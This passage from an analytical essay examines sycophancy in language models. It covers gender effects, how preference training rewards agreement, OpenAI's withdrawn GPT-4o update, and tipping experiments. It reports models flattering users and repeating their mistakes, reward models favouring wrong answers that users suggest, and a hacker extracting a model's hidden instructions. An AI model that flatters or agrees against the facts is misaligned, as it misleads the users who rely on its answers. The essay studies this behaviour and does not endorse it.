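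Jain and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by gender in either the advice or the political explanations. The scenarios never stated the user's gender, although most of the conversations and profiles did. With 19 men and 17 women, the study could only have detected large differences. Among participants who weren't liberal, the estimated increase in sycophancy for Gemini with memory profiles was 7.6 points smaller for men than for others, with a margin of error running from about 15 points smaller to no difference. So the lack of significant differences doesn't contradict the earlier finding that some models are gentler with people who mention a husband or boyfriend.

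A model might also guess what users want from the conversation, which can matter even when their gender is a poor guide to their opinions. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the likely state of mind of people seeking personal advice in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. The researchers then trained linear probes on such assumptions and could make answers more or less sycophantic by steering along the probes' directions. If a model assumed more often that women wanted reassurance, it could validate them more without attributing any opinion to them. This is a hypothesis, because the study didn't compare women with men.

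The romantic-companion study varied the user's gender, but its users hinted at the answer they wanted, so the models didn't have to infer it from gender. A direct test would ask opinion questions with only "I am a woman" or "I am a man" added, and separately have the model predict each user's opinion. It would include some questions on which the model predicts that women and men disagree, and others on which it predicts no difference. If answers differ by gender only where the model predicts disagreement, and the difference disappears when users state their own views, the predicted opinion is probably causing the difference. If answers differ equally on both kinds of question, the cause is something else about the word "woman".

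## How preference training can reward agreement

Preference training is the usual explanation for why models agree with their users, including when they only infer what the users think. If raters choose answers that agree with them a little too often, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the finished model may agree much too often.

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter version of this process and a cheaper one. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers themselves. AI feedback replaces the human raters with another language model, at roughly a tenth of the cost. In both versions, a person or a model still has to decide which answer is better, and the instructions can be vague. In one influential project at Anthropic, the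 researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

### From a slight preference to a training signal

Anthropic published those crowdworkers' choices in a collection called HH-RLHF. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. Excluding ties, crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer 58.8% of the time.

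The formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability *P* of a rater choosing answer 1 also works backwards:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P / (1 − P) is 35.5 / 24.9, and its natural logarithm is about 0.35. A reward model that learned only this pattern would score the more agreeable answer 0.35 points higher.

The training algorithm then has to turn scores into changes in the language model. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each with the rest of the group:

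advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight equally good answers, of which four agree with the user. The agreeing answers score 0.35 and the others 0, so the average is 0.175 and the standard deviation is also 0.175. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the agreeing answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If raters had preferred agreement 99% of the time, the gap in scores would have been 4.6 points, but the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, which reflects how strongly raters preferred agreement.

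Real answers also differ in quality, which reduces the effect. If those differences alone gave the scores a standard deviation of 1 point, agreeing would add only about 0.35 to an answer's advantage. But that addition could favour agreement on every prompt in which the user makes a claim.

### Whether raters prefer agreement for its own sake

Raters may choose agreeable answers because the user is right, or because those answers are better in other ways. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to separate these reasons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large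 preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the same data.

With the other features held constant, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the rater's choice. But no feature changed the probability that a rater would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated users who were right from users who were wrong, which Sharma and colleagues had not done, and added two more collections. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one.

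| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement is for agreeing with users who are right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when users were wrong about morals or relationships. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that disagreed with such users. Whether preference training rewards agreeing with users who are wrong therefore depends on whose choices a developer collects and what instructions those people are given.

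Even when users in the data are mostly right, a reward model can learn to reward agreement itself, because detecting that a response agrees with the user is easier than also detecting whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train reward models on the three collections to test it.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, with several replies to each. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare correction explained nothing, so the model may have been rewarding detail. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, though for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing reply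 was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

During reinforcement learning with this preference model, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to whether users liked a text, and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, repeated mistakes and agreement with wrong answers both became less common. The same preference model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how developers use it and on the answers they start from.

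### Reward models that follow the user's suggestion

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. They kept only the multiple-choice questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest. Then they added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong option.

The reward models now preferred the wrong option in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The oldest, a DeBERTa model, had the highest rate, but a recent one from AllenAI reached 58.3%. If developers trained a chatbot on these scores, it would often receive a higher score for repeating the user's mistake than for giving an answer the reward model had previously ranked first.

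Some of those first-place rankings were due to chance. With four options, a reward model that cannot identify the right answer will rank it first a quarter of the time. For such a model, following the user's suggestion is quite reasonable. This matters most for DeBERTa, which in a separate test did no better than chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions to maths problems.

Fein and colleagues next tried to remove the bias from the activations. They averaged the activations for answers that agreed with the user's suggestion, did the same for answers that disagreed, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. They then removed whatever part of each activation lay along it:

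new activations = old activations − (*p* · old activations) × *p*

If this direction represented only unjustified agreement, removing it would make the reward models follow wrong suggestions less often without changing how often they follow correct ones. The table gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The wrong suggestions are for questions the reward model had answered correctly, and the correct suggestions are for questions it had got wrong.

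| Reward model | Followed wrong suggestions: before | After removal | Followed right suggestions: before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 78.5% | 61.1% | 24.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 42.2% | 69.1% | 24.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 22.3% | 35.3% | 26.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 46.9% | 50.2% | 29.0% |

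AllenAI-Llama-8B followed more wrong suggestions than before and far fewer right ones. Across all five reward models and four sets of questions, following wrong suggestions became less common in 17 of 20 comparisons and more common in three, though only AllenAI-Llama-8B's increase on GSM8K was statistically significant. Following right suggestions became less common in 18 of the 20.

Even the clearest successes had this drawback. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed 16.0% of wrong suggestions after the correction, down from 36.5%, but it also followed only 16.8% of right ones, down from 57.0%. Fein and colleagues found that a simple classifier couldn't cleanly separate justified from unjustified agreement in any of the reward models' activations. Removing one direction therefore mostly reduced agreement of every kind. A better correction would need to use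 information about whether the user is right.

Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models and didn't train chatbots on the models' scores, so we can't tell from these percentages how sycophantic the resulting chatbots would be.

### Agreement as a by-product of kindness

Developers can also reward agreement without asking for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". Those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users, even when the users had their facts wrong.

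The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, using an AI judge to score the answers. For each value, the judge followed these instructions for one copy and instructions that favoured the opposite for another. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained towards their opposites. The rate was higher in the copy trained towards the value for all 20 values, and the overall difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000.

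However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding instruction can lead a judge to reward agreement, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a larger effect with no raters or reward model at all. They took replies from real chatbot conversations and rewrote them in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies. The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets of test questions:

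| Questions about | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The abstract's headline figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages. The statistical model's overall estimate is 7.43 points.

On the same questions, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models was 7.43 points when the user stated no wrong belief and 11 points when the user did. About two-thirds of the 11-point gap was therefore present even when the user had expressed nothing to agree with. When the user expressed sadness but no wrong belief, the gap was 11.9 points. Warmth training seems to have made the models less accurate in general and also more sycophantic.

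Further training alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, so the comparison narrows down the cause but doesn't prove that it was warmth.

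Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing tends to come with a reluctance to contradict people, and that models learn the two together. If so, preference training could produce agreement even if raters liked only the warmth.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days after completing the release, it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

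*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account, explains that OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal subtracts 1 point from a flattering answer's score and the thumbs ratings add 3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs ratings have 20%, the net effect is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 points, and training discourages flattery. If the weights change to 70% and 30% and the signals stay the same, the net effect is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2 points, and training encourages it.

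OpenAI's checks before the release were poorly suited to finding the problem and included no test for sycophancy. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but the new signal already rewarded users' approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results.

This account fits the theory well, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and hasn't published tests of the model with each change removed in turn. Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI says it edited those instructions as a quick remedy before restoring the old model, so the two versions would have differed whatever caused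 the problem.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and developers now report on sycophancy when they publish new models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic, assessing its own model, calls sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6 but expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. That reservation suggests that a lower sycophancy score isn't enough by itself, since a model can achieve one by being needlessly discouraging.

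### What the explanation predicts about gender

A general reward for agreement would lead models to agree too much with everyone. It doesn't explain why they would treat women and men differently, or recommend lower salaries to women who have expressed no opinion about their pay. It also doesn't easily explain why a model would move away from the user, as Kimi K2.5 did when users stated political opinions. In disputes about money, training that rewards fairness may also move a model away from the user.

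Preference training can create a gender difference only if something in the process varies with gender. Raters might reward agreement more when the user seems to be a woman, or the model might guess that women and men hold different opinions. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared raters' choices by the user's gender, but any preference dataset that records the user's gender would allow this comparison.

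The way people write could also affect how often models agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models and found an average rate of 34.2% when users signalled that they weren't open to disagreement, against 14.0% when they signalled that they were. Raters also preferred validating answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. If women hedge their claims more often than men, models may correct women more readily and flatter men more. This gender difference in sycophancy would be the opposite of the one people usually suspect, and it could arise without the model inferring anyone's gender. Nobody has tested this, and hedging a claim with "I think" is not quite the same as signalling openness to disagreement.

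Details about the user can also increase agreement. In the same 14 models, a short profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points when the question had been written for that user. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. But the profiles described whole personas, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of gender.

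Even a reward that is identical for women and men can change an existing gap between them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before preference training a model wrongly agrees with 20% of one group's claims and 30% of the other's, and that training triples the odds of agreeing for both. The rates become 43% and 56%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 13. A wider gap after training therefore does not prove that raters favoured one group.

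The original gap might come from the base model's training text. That text describes women and men differently, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce some of the differences. This is the main rival explanation for stereotyped answers, and it fits the salary advice better than a reward for agreement does. The best evidence for it so far is indirect. In OpenAI's study of users' names, the models showed less gender stereotyping after reinforcement learning than before. If raters' preferences were the main source of the stereotypes, reinforcement learning should have increased them.

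That comparison can't separate the effects of the original training text from those of instruction tuning, because the earlier versions had probably been through both. It is similarly unclear how much each stage contributes to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier stages had probably contributed. To find out when a gender difference starts, researchers would need to give the same model matched prompts after each stage of training, including prompts in which a woman and a man state the same wrong belief.

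## What happens when the model is promised money

Preference training rewards a model with scores, not money, and the scores stop when training ends. A user who types "I'll tip you $200" only adds text to the prompt. Like any other text in the prompt, the offer can change the answer. A popular claim from late 2023 was that such offers improve answers.

### How the claim began

eDiscovery Today's *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (2023) traces the claim to Theia Vogel, a programmer who had joked online about ChatGPT wanting a tip for checking code. Another user wondered whether a tip would improve its performance, so Vogel tried it. She asked for some code and added either "I won't tip, by the way" or a promise of $20 or $200 "for a perfect solution". She repeated the experiment five times.

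Search Engine Journal, which called the test informal and unscientific, reported that replies were 2% shorter than with the plain request when Vogel refused to tip, 6% longer when she promised $20 and 11% longer when she promised $200. These figures measure only length, but Windows Central covered the test under the headline *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*.

Five repeats are also too few to rule out chance. Suppose the length of a reply typically varies by 15% from run to run. The average of five replies then has a standard error of about 7%. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 9%, so an increase of 11% could easily arise by chance.

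The prompt that promises $200 also includes a request for "a perfect solution", which the plain prompt doesn't, and that request alone may lead to longer code. To isolate the effect of the money, Vogel would have had to compare this prompt with one that asked for a perfect solution without offering money.

In early 2024, another programmer asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for stories of exactly 200 characters, a goal that a computer can check. With 100 stories per prompt, promises of $500 and $100,000 brought the lengths closer to the target, but a promise of $1,000 made the stories longer on average. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. In a second test, GPT-4 rated articles written under 100 combinations of rewards and threats. The ratings followed no pattern, and one of the highest-rated articles came from a prompt with neither.

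### Tips from nothing to $1,000

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested how offering a tip affects models' answers to questions with known answers. They used eleven tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence is grammatical, and collected 11,000 answers for each version of the prompt. They turned off random sampling. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Llama 2, all now obsolete. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

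| Sentence added | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| Promise of $1 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| Promise of $10 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| Promise of $100 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| Promise of $1,000 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Tips made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy was slightly lower with any of the added sentences, whether they promised money or refused it. Adding a space to the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of its 11,000 answers, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points because some changes were improvements and others were new mistakes.

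The smallest Llama model gained about 10 points from a promise of $1 or $10, but without a tip it scored 41.8%, about what random guessing would achieve. Eight of the eleven tasks have two possible answers, one has three, one has four, and the maths task has no list to choose from, so guessing would average about 42% if all the tasks count equally. The extra sentence may have changed how often the model gave a usable answer, or which option it chose by default. Rewording the question as a command, with no mention of money, also raised its accuracy, to 49.4%.

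Salinas and Morstatter suggest that larger models are less sensitive to such additions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results fit that, but Llama 2 70B's don't. Llama's accuracy fell with each larger tip, and with $1,000 it was 8 points lower than with no added sentence. The fall is too large and too regular to be due to chance.

These results also conflict with earlier work by Bsharat and colleagues, whose recommendation to promise a tip was based on people's judgments of the answers' quality and correctness. Salinas and Morstatter instead checked the answers against known correct ones, and found much smaller benefits in every model except the smallest.

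### A thousand dollars and a trillion dollars

The tests so far used easy tasks or loose measures of quality. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, August 2025) used two sets of difficult questions and many repeats. One set, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% right. The other has 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options.

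Five models answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts. One prompt added nothing to the question. Two promised a tip of either $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. Most of the others made threats, such as punching the model, reporting it to HR or kicking a puppy.

Neither tip produced a notable gain. Across both sets of questions, 15 of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5% threshold. However, 14 of the 15 came from two older Gemini Flash models. All eight comparisons for a model on one set of questions use the same baseline, so an unusually high or low baseline can make several of them significant at once. Failures to answer also caused some of the differences. One prompt contained an email threatening to shut the model down, and the Gemini models sometimes discussed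 the email instead of the question.

The one large improvement came from a prompt that combined a promise of money with a story. In the story, the model desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and the model would receive $1 billion for doing a good job. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost 10 points higher on the engineering questions with this prompt. Simpler tips had no comparable effect, so the money probably wasn't responsible. The hint to check its work is a more likely cause, but the experiment can't separate the hint's effect from that of the rest of the story.

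The experiment that found "no reliable gain" could easily have missed a benefit of 1 or 2 points from a tip, because its confidence intervals are wide. In one published comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy differed by 4 points between the plain prompt and a prompt with a sentence about the user's career, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.5 points.

### How much a single question can swing by chance

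Meincke and colleagues found that changing the prompt barely moved average accuracy but had large effects on individual questions. On GPQA Diamond, it raised accuracy on one question by as much as 36 percentage points and lowered it on another by as much as 28. They conclude that nobody can predict which questions a prompt will help or hurt.

Chance alone can produce swings of this size. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, with or without a tip, and answers *n* times under each prompt. The standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is

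√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If *p* is 50% and *n* is 25, this is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 14 percentage points. A 14-point difference on such a question is therefore not unusual, even if the tip has no effect.

A gain of 36 points means nine more correct answers out of 25. If the tip had no effect, the probability of a gain at least that large on one question chosen in advance would be under 1%. But the 36 points come from the most extreme of many questions. If 198 differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard error of 14 points, the largest is on average about 39 points (2.75 standard errors), even when the tip has no effect.

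This figure is based on the unrealistic assumption that the model gets every question right half the time. If it got every question right 90% of the time, the standard error would be only about 8.5 points, and the largest of 198 gains would average about 23 points. But even if the model were right about half the time on only 60 of the 198 questions, the largest gain among those 60 would still average about 33 points by chance. The experiment also compared eight altered prompts with the plain one in each of five models, so an extreme result could have occurred by chance in any of 40 comparisons.

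So the 36 points don't show that any prompt helped on any question. Some of the effects on single questions may be real. Asking the most improved questions another 25 times under both prompts would reveal them, because real gains would mostly remain while gains due to chance would, on average, disappear. If most of the swings are noise, that would also explain the failure to predict which questions benefit.

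### Fifty cents per correct answer

Experimental economists often pay people to do dull tasks, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table, and measure how hard they work. Online participants might now give these tasks to a language model. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how well 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do them. The models ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

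The instructions also varied. Besides a neutral prompt, there were four versions. Two promised $0.50 per correct answer and two ruled out any payment, and one of each pair told the model that it was a human participant. Each model attempted each of the eight tasks 20 times per version, for a total of 3,680 attempts per row of the table.

| Instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral, no mention of money | 68.5% |
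| No payment | 68.1% |
| $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Human participant, no payment | 68.6% |
| Human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

This is a better comparison than the early tests made, because all the versions include the same instruction to solve each task as accurately as possible. The payment added half a point when the models had no human persona, and nothing when they played a person who works for money.

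An average can hide effects that cancel out, so Belotti and colleagues also examined every combination of model and task. Most differences between the paid and unpaid versions were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and they went in both directions. If money had helped a particular model on a particular task, it should have tended to help both with and without the human persona, but the two sets of differences did not systematically resemble each other. The single-question results in the Wharton test need roughly this kind of repeat.

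The result is less general because four of the study's eight tasks were too easy to leave much room for improvement. Average accuracy on those four ranged from 90% for completing number sequences to 100% for addition. Any benefit would have had to come mostly from the other four, which were transcribing distorted text (77.4% average accuracy), copying strings of symbols (37.0%), counting zeros (27.2%) and Sudoku (25.0%).

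A limit on answer length could also have hidden a benefit of promising money. Belotti and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, including any reasoning the model wrote out first, and marked longer answers as wrong. If the promise had led a model to work longer on a Sudoku, the extra reasoning could have pushed its answer over the limit.

Some of the printed p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the published estimates and standard errors still don't support the hypothesis that payment works. None of the differences between versions is larger than about 0.7 standard errors. Converted roughly into accuracy, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 2 when the standard prompt offers payment instead of no payment. A larger average benefit is unlikely on these tasks under this cap.

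### Whether a model has any effort to adjust

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that models, unlike people, can't work harder for better pay. In their account, each query triggers a fixed computation that depends on the model's architecture, so the model always works at its maximum, regardless of the promised reward.

This is broadly right for a single token, since a typical model does about the same amount of calculation for each token it produces. But the work that goes into a whole answer also depends on its length:

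total computation ≈ computation per token × number of tokens

The wording of a prompt can easily change how many tokens a model produces. Asking for a detailed proof produces more than asking for a yes or no. The difference is greatest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and can use those steps to find and correct mistakes. Some models also let users adjust the reasoning effort, which Belotti and colleagues set to "high".

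Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) report direct evidence against the explanation in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They gave five models, all from 2024 or early 2025, more than 1,300 small tasks, including programming, summarising and creative writing. Each task came either alone or after one of ten sentences meant to raise or lower motivation. Another language model then graded the answers for quality and apparent effort.

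When the added sentence described the task as futile or meaningless, the answers became shorter and scored lower for effort and overall performance. Part of this effect is obedience, since the sentence about futility included the words "no point in trying hard".

A promise of $1,000 had less consistent effects. It raised the motivation that the models reported on a scale from 0 to 100, and when they could choose between two tasks, they more often chose the one with the reward. But the promise didn't reliably improve their work. The threat of losing money made answers longer, and in every model except Llama 3.1 8B it raised effort and performance more than the promise of a gain did.

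Nahum and colleagues compare this with loss aversion in people, but make no claim about what the models experience. Mentioning a penalty may simply signal that mistakes matter, much as "check this carefully" would, and the models may respond with longer answers. The grader may also give longer answers higher scores, so the higher scores don't prove that the answers were more accurate.

Reported motivation is also weak evidence that a reward matters to a model. The reports correlated with performance (about 0.33 when the models gave them before the task), but the task could affect both without either causing the other. For example, a model asked to count from one to a billion reports little motivation and can't finish the task.

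So models can adjust their effort to some extent, at least in how much they write and how thorough it appears. Something else must explain why the $0.50 promise failed.

### Asking for better work and offering a reward for it

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) compared rewards with direct requests on the same tasks. They first asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country, and used the choices to give each outcome a score. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the model was to choose the higher-scoring outcome. The scores predicted 94% of the choices the researchers held back, so each model's choices were consistent.

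They then offered these outcomes as rewards for good writing. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's text won a competition. One version named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. The tasks were an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure and a translation from Chinese. Three language models, which couldn't see the reward, judged which of the two texts was better.

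In separate comparisons, the researchers kept the reward the same and either added a strong appeal to do well or changed the model's role from "skilled" to "world-class". They also tested rewards that most developers train models to avoid by comparing a harmful outcome with a competition that offered no outcome. The table shows how often the first version won, excluding ties.

| First version | Second version | First version won |
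|---|---|---|
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role | "Skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Outcome the model prefers | Outcome it disfavours | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model prefers | Ordinary prompt without an appeal | 48.6% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal clearly improved the output in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The preferred outcomes didn't clearly improve it in any of them, and their overall win rate of 51.2% was compatible with chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The judges declared a tie in 54% of those comparisons.

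Several checks make it unlikely that the experiment missed a sizeable effect. The models had room to improve, because the appeal led to better work than the ordinary prompt did, even though the preferred outcomes didn't. Larger differences in preference didn't lead to larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason first didn't help on the essay task. The models also didn't ignore the sentence about the reward, since harmful outcomes made the writing worse even after the researchers had removed refusals.

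The 76.8% figure may overstate how much the appeal improved the answers, because part of the gain came from length. With the appeal, essays were about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But a separate grader also found deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete plans in the reports. In translation, where the source text limits the length, the versions written with the appeal still won 61.8% of the time.

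None of the offered outcomes was money for the model, so this experiment doesn't directly test tips. Belotti and colleagues did test money, but mostly on tasks with short, exact answers, where there is little to improve besides the reasoning. The two studies therefore partly fill each other's gaps. The appeal worked, so models can vary their effort. But offering outcomes they had said they preferred didn't lead to better work, so they don't seem to work harder for what they prefer. The simplest reading that fits both studies is that models respond to the requests in a prompt and not to the rewards offered in return.

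This reading could also explain why some tips seemed to work. "I'm going to tip $200 for a perfect solution" contains a request for a perfect solution, and the request may be the part that matters. The most direct test has not yet been done. It would use Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks with four prompts: one with the appeal, one with a promise of payment, one with both, and one with neither. If the reading is right, the promise of payment should add little, with or without the appeal.

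### What models choose and what they work for

A model can consistently prefer one outcome and yet do nothing extra to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman argue that we can't assume a model's choices reflect a desire that also affects its behaviour, as we would with a person. A consistent ranking shows only that the model answers similar questions consistently, which it could do by reproducing judgements common in its training.

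The same caution applies when Nahum and colleagues let models choose between tasks. Choosing the one with a $1,000 reward is sensible, because the prompt presents the reward as an advantage. Doing the task better is a different behaviour, and the reward had no consistent effect on it.

Models' stated preferences predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which these preferences predicted models' advice about donations and some of their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice about donations is closer to the original question than writing a better essay is, since the model again compares outcomes.

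A similar gap appears in games with monetary payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then uses those estimates to predict the outcomes of games the models play. The comparison covers only the final round, when players have no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual outcomes most consistently for the model's own monetary payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the effect of the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

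So a model's answers about how much it values money are a poor guide to how it acts when a prompt gives it a payoff. Payoffs can still matter in a game, where they help determine which move is best, but a tip for answering a chemistry question doesn't change which answer is correct.

### Why an effect of a tip is usually not sycophancy

A promise to tip for a correct answer doesn't favour any particular option, so if it changes the model's answer, that usually shows only that the model is sensitive to wording. If Llama 2 70B makes more mistakes after such a promise, the change isn't sycophancy, because the person wanted correct answers.

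A longer answer isn't sycophantic either if the user asked for a thorough one. Extra length that only makes the answer look more impressive is a fault in quality, not agreement with the user.

The case is different when the payment depends on a particular answer, as in "I'll tip you $100 if you agree that my business plan is sound." The offer reveals what the user wants to hear, so praising a bad plan would be sycophantic. As with a bet, the money might have no effect beyond that of the wish, which the user could also express by writing "I hope you'll agree that my business plan is sound."

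Even a neutral tip could indirectly make a model more sycophantic by strengthening the effect of an opinion the user has also stated. The tipping experiments can't detect this because their users had no opinion about the answer. A test would need four versions of a question: one with a tip, one with a wrong suggestion from the user, one with both, and one with neither.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" this often:

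| | No tip | Tip for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| User gives no opinion | 2% | 3% |
| User thinks it is Sydney | 20% | 30% |

The tip raises the error rate by 1 point when the user has no opinion and by 10 points when the user suggests Sydney. The extra 9 points would be evidence that the tip makes the model defer more to the user. If the error rate rose by 10 points in both rows, the tip would simply have made the model less accurate.

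## What happens when someone in the conversation stands to gain money

Unlike a model offered a tip, a person can spend the money they gain. If a user has bet on the answer to a question, the bet shouldn't change the model's answer. But if a doctor earns a fee for prescribing the drug a user asks about, the model should be more doubtful of the doctor's recommendation.

### A bet between the user and a friend

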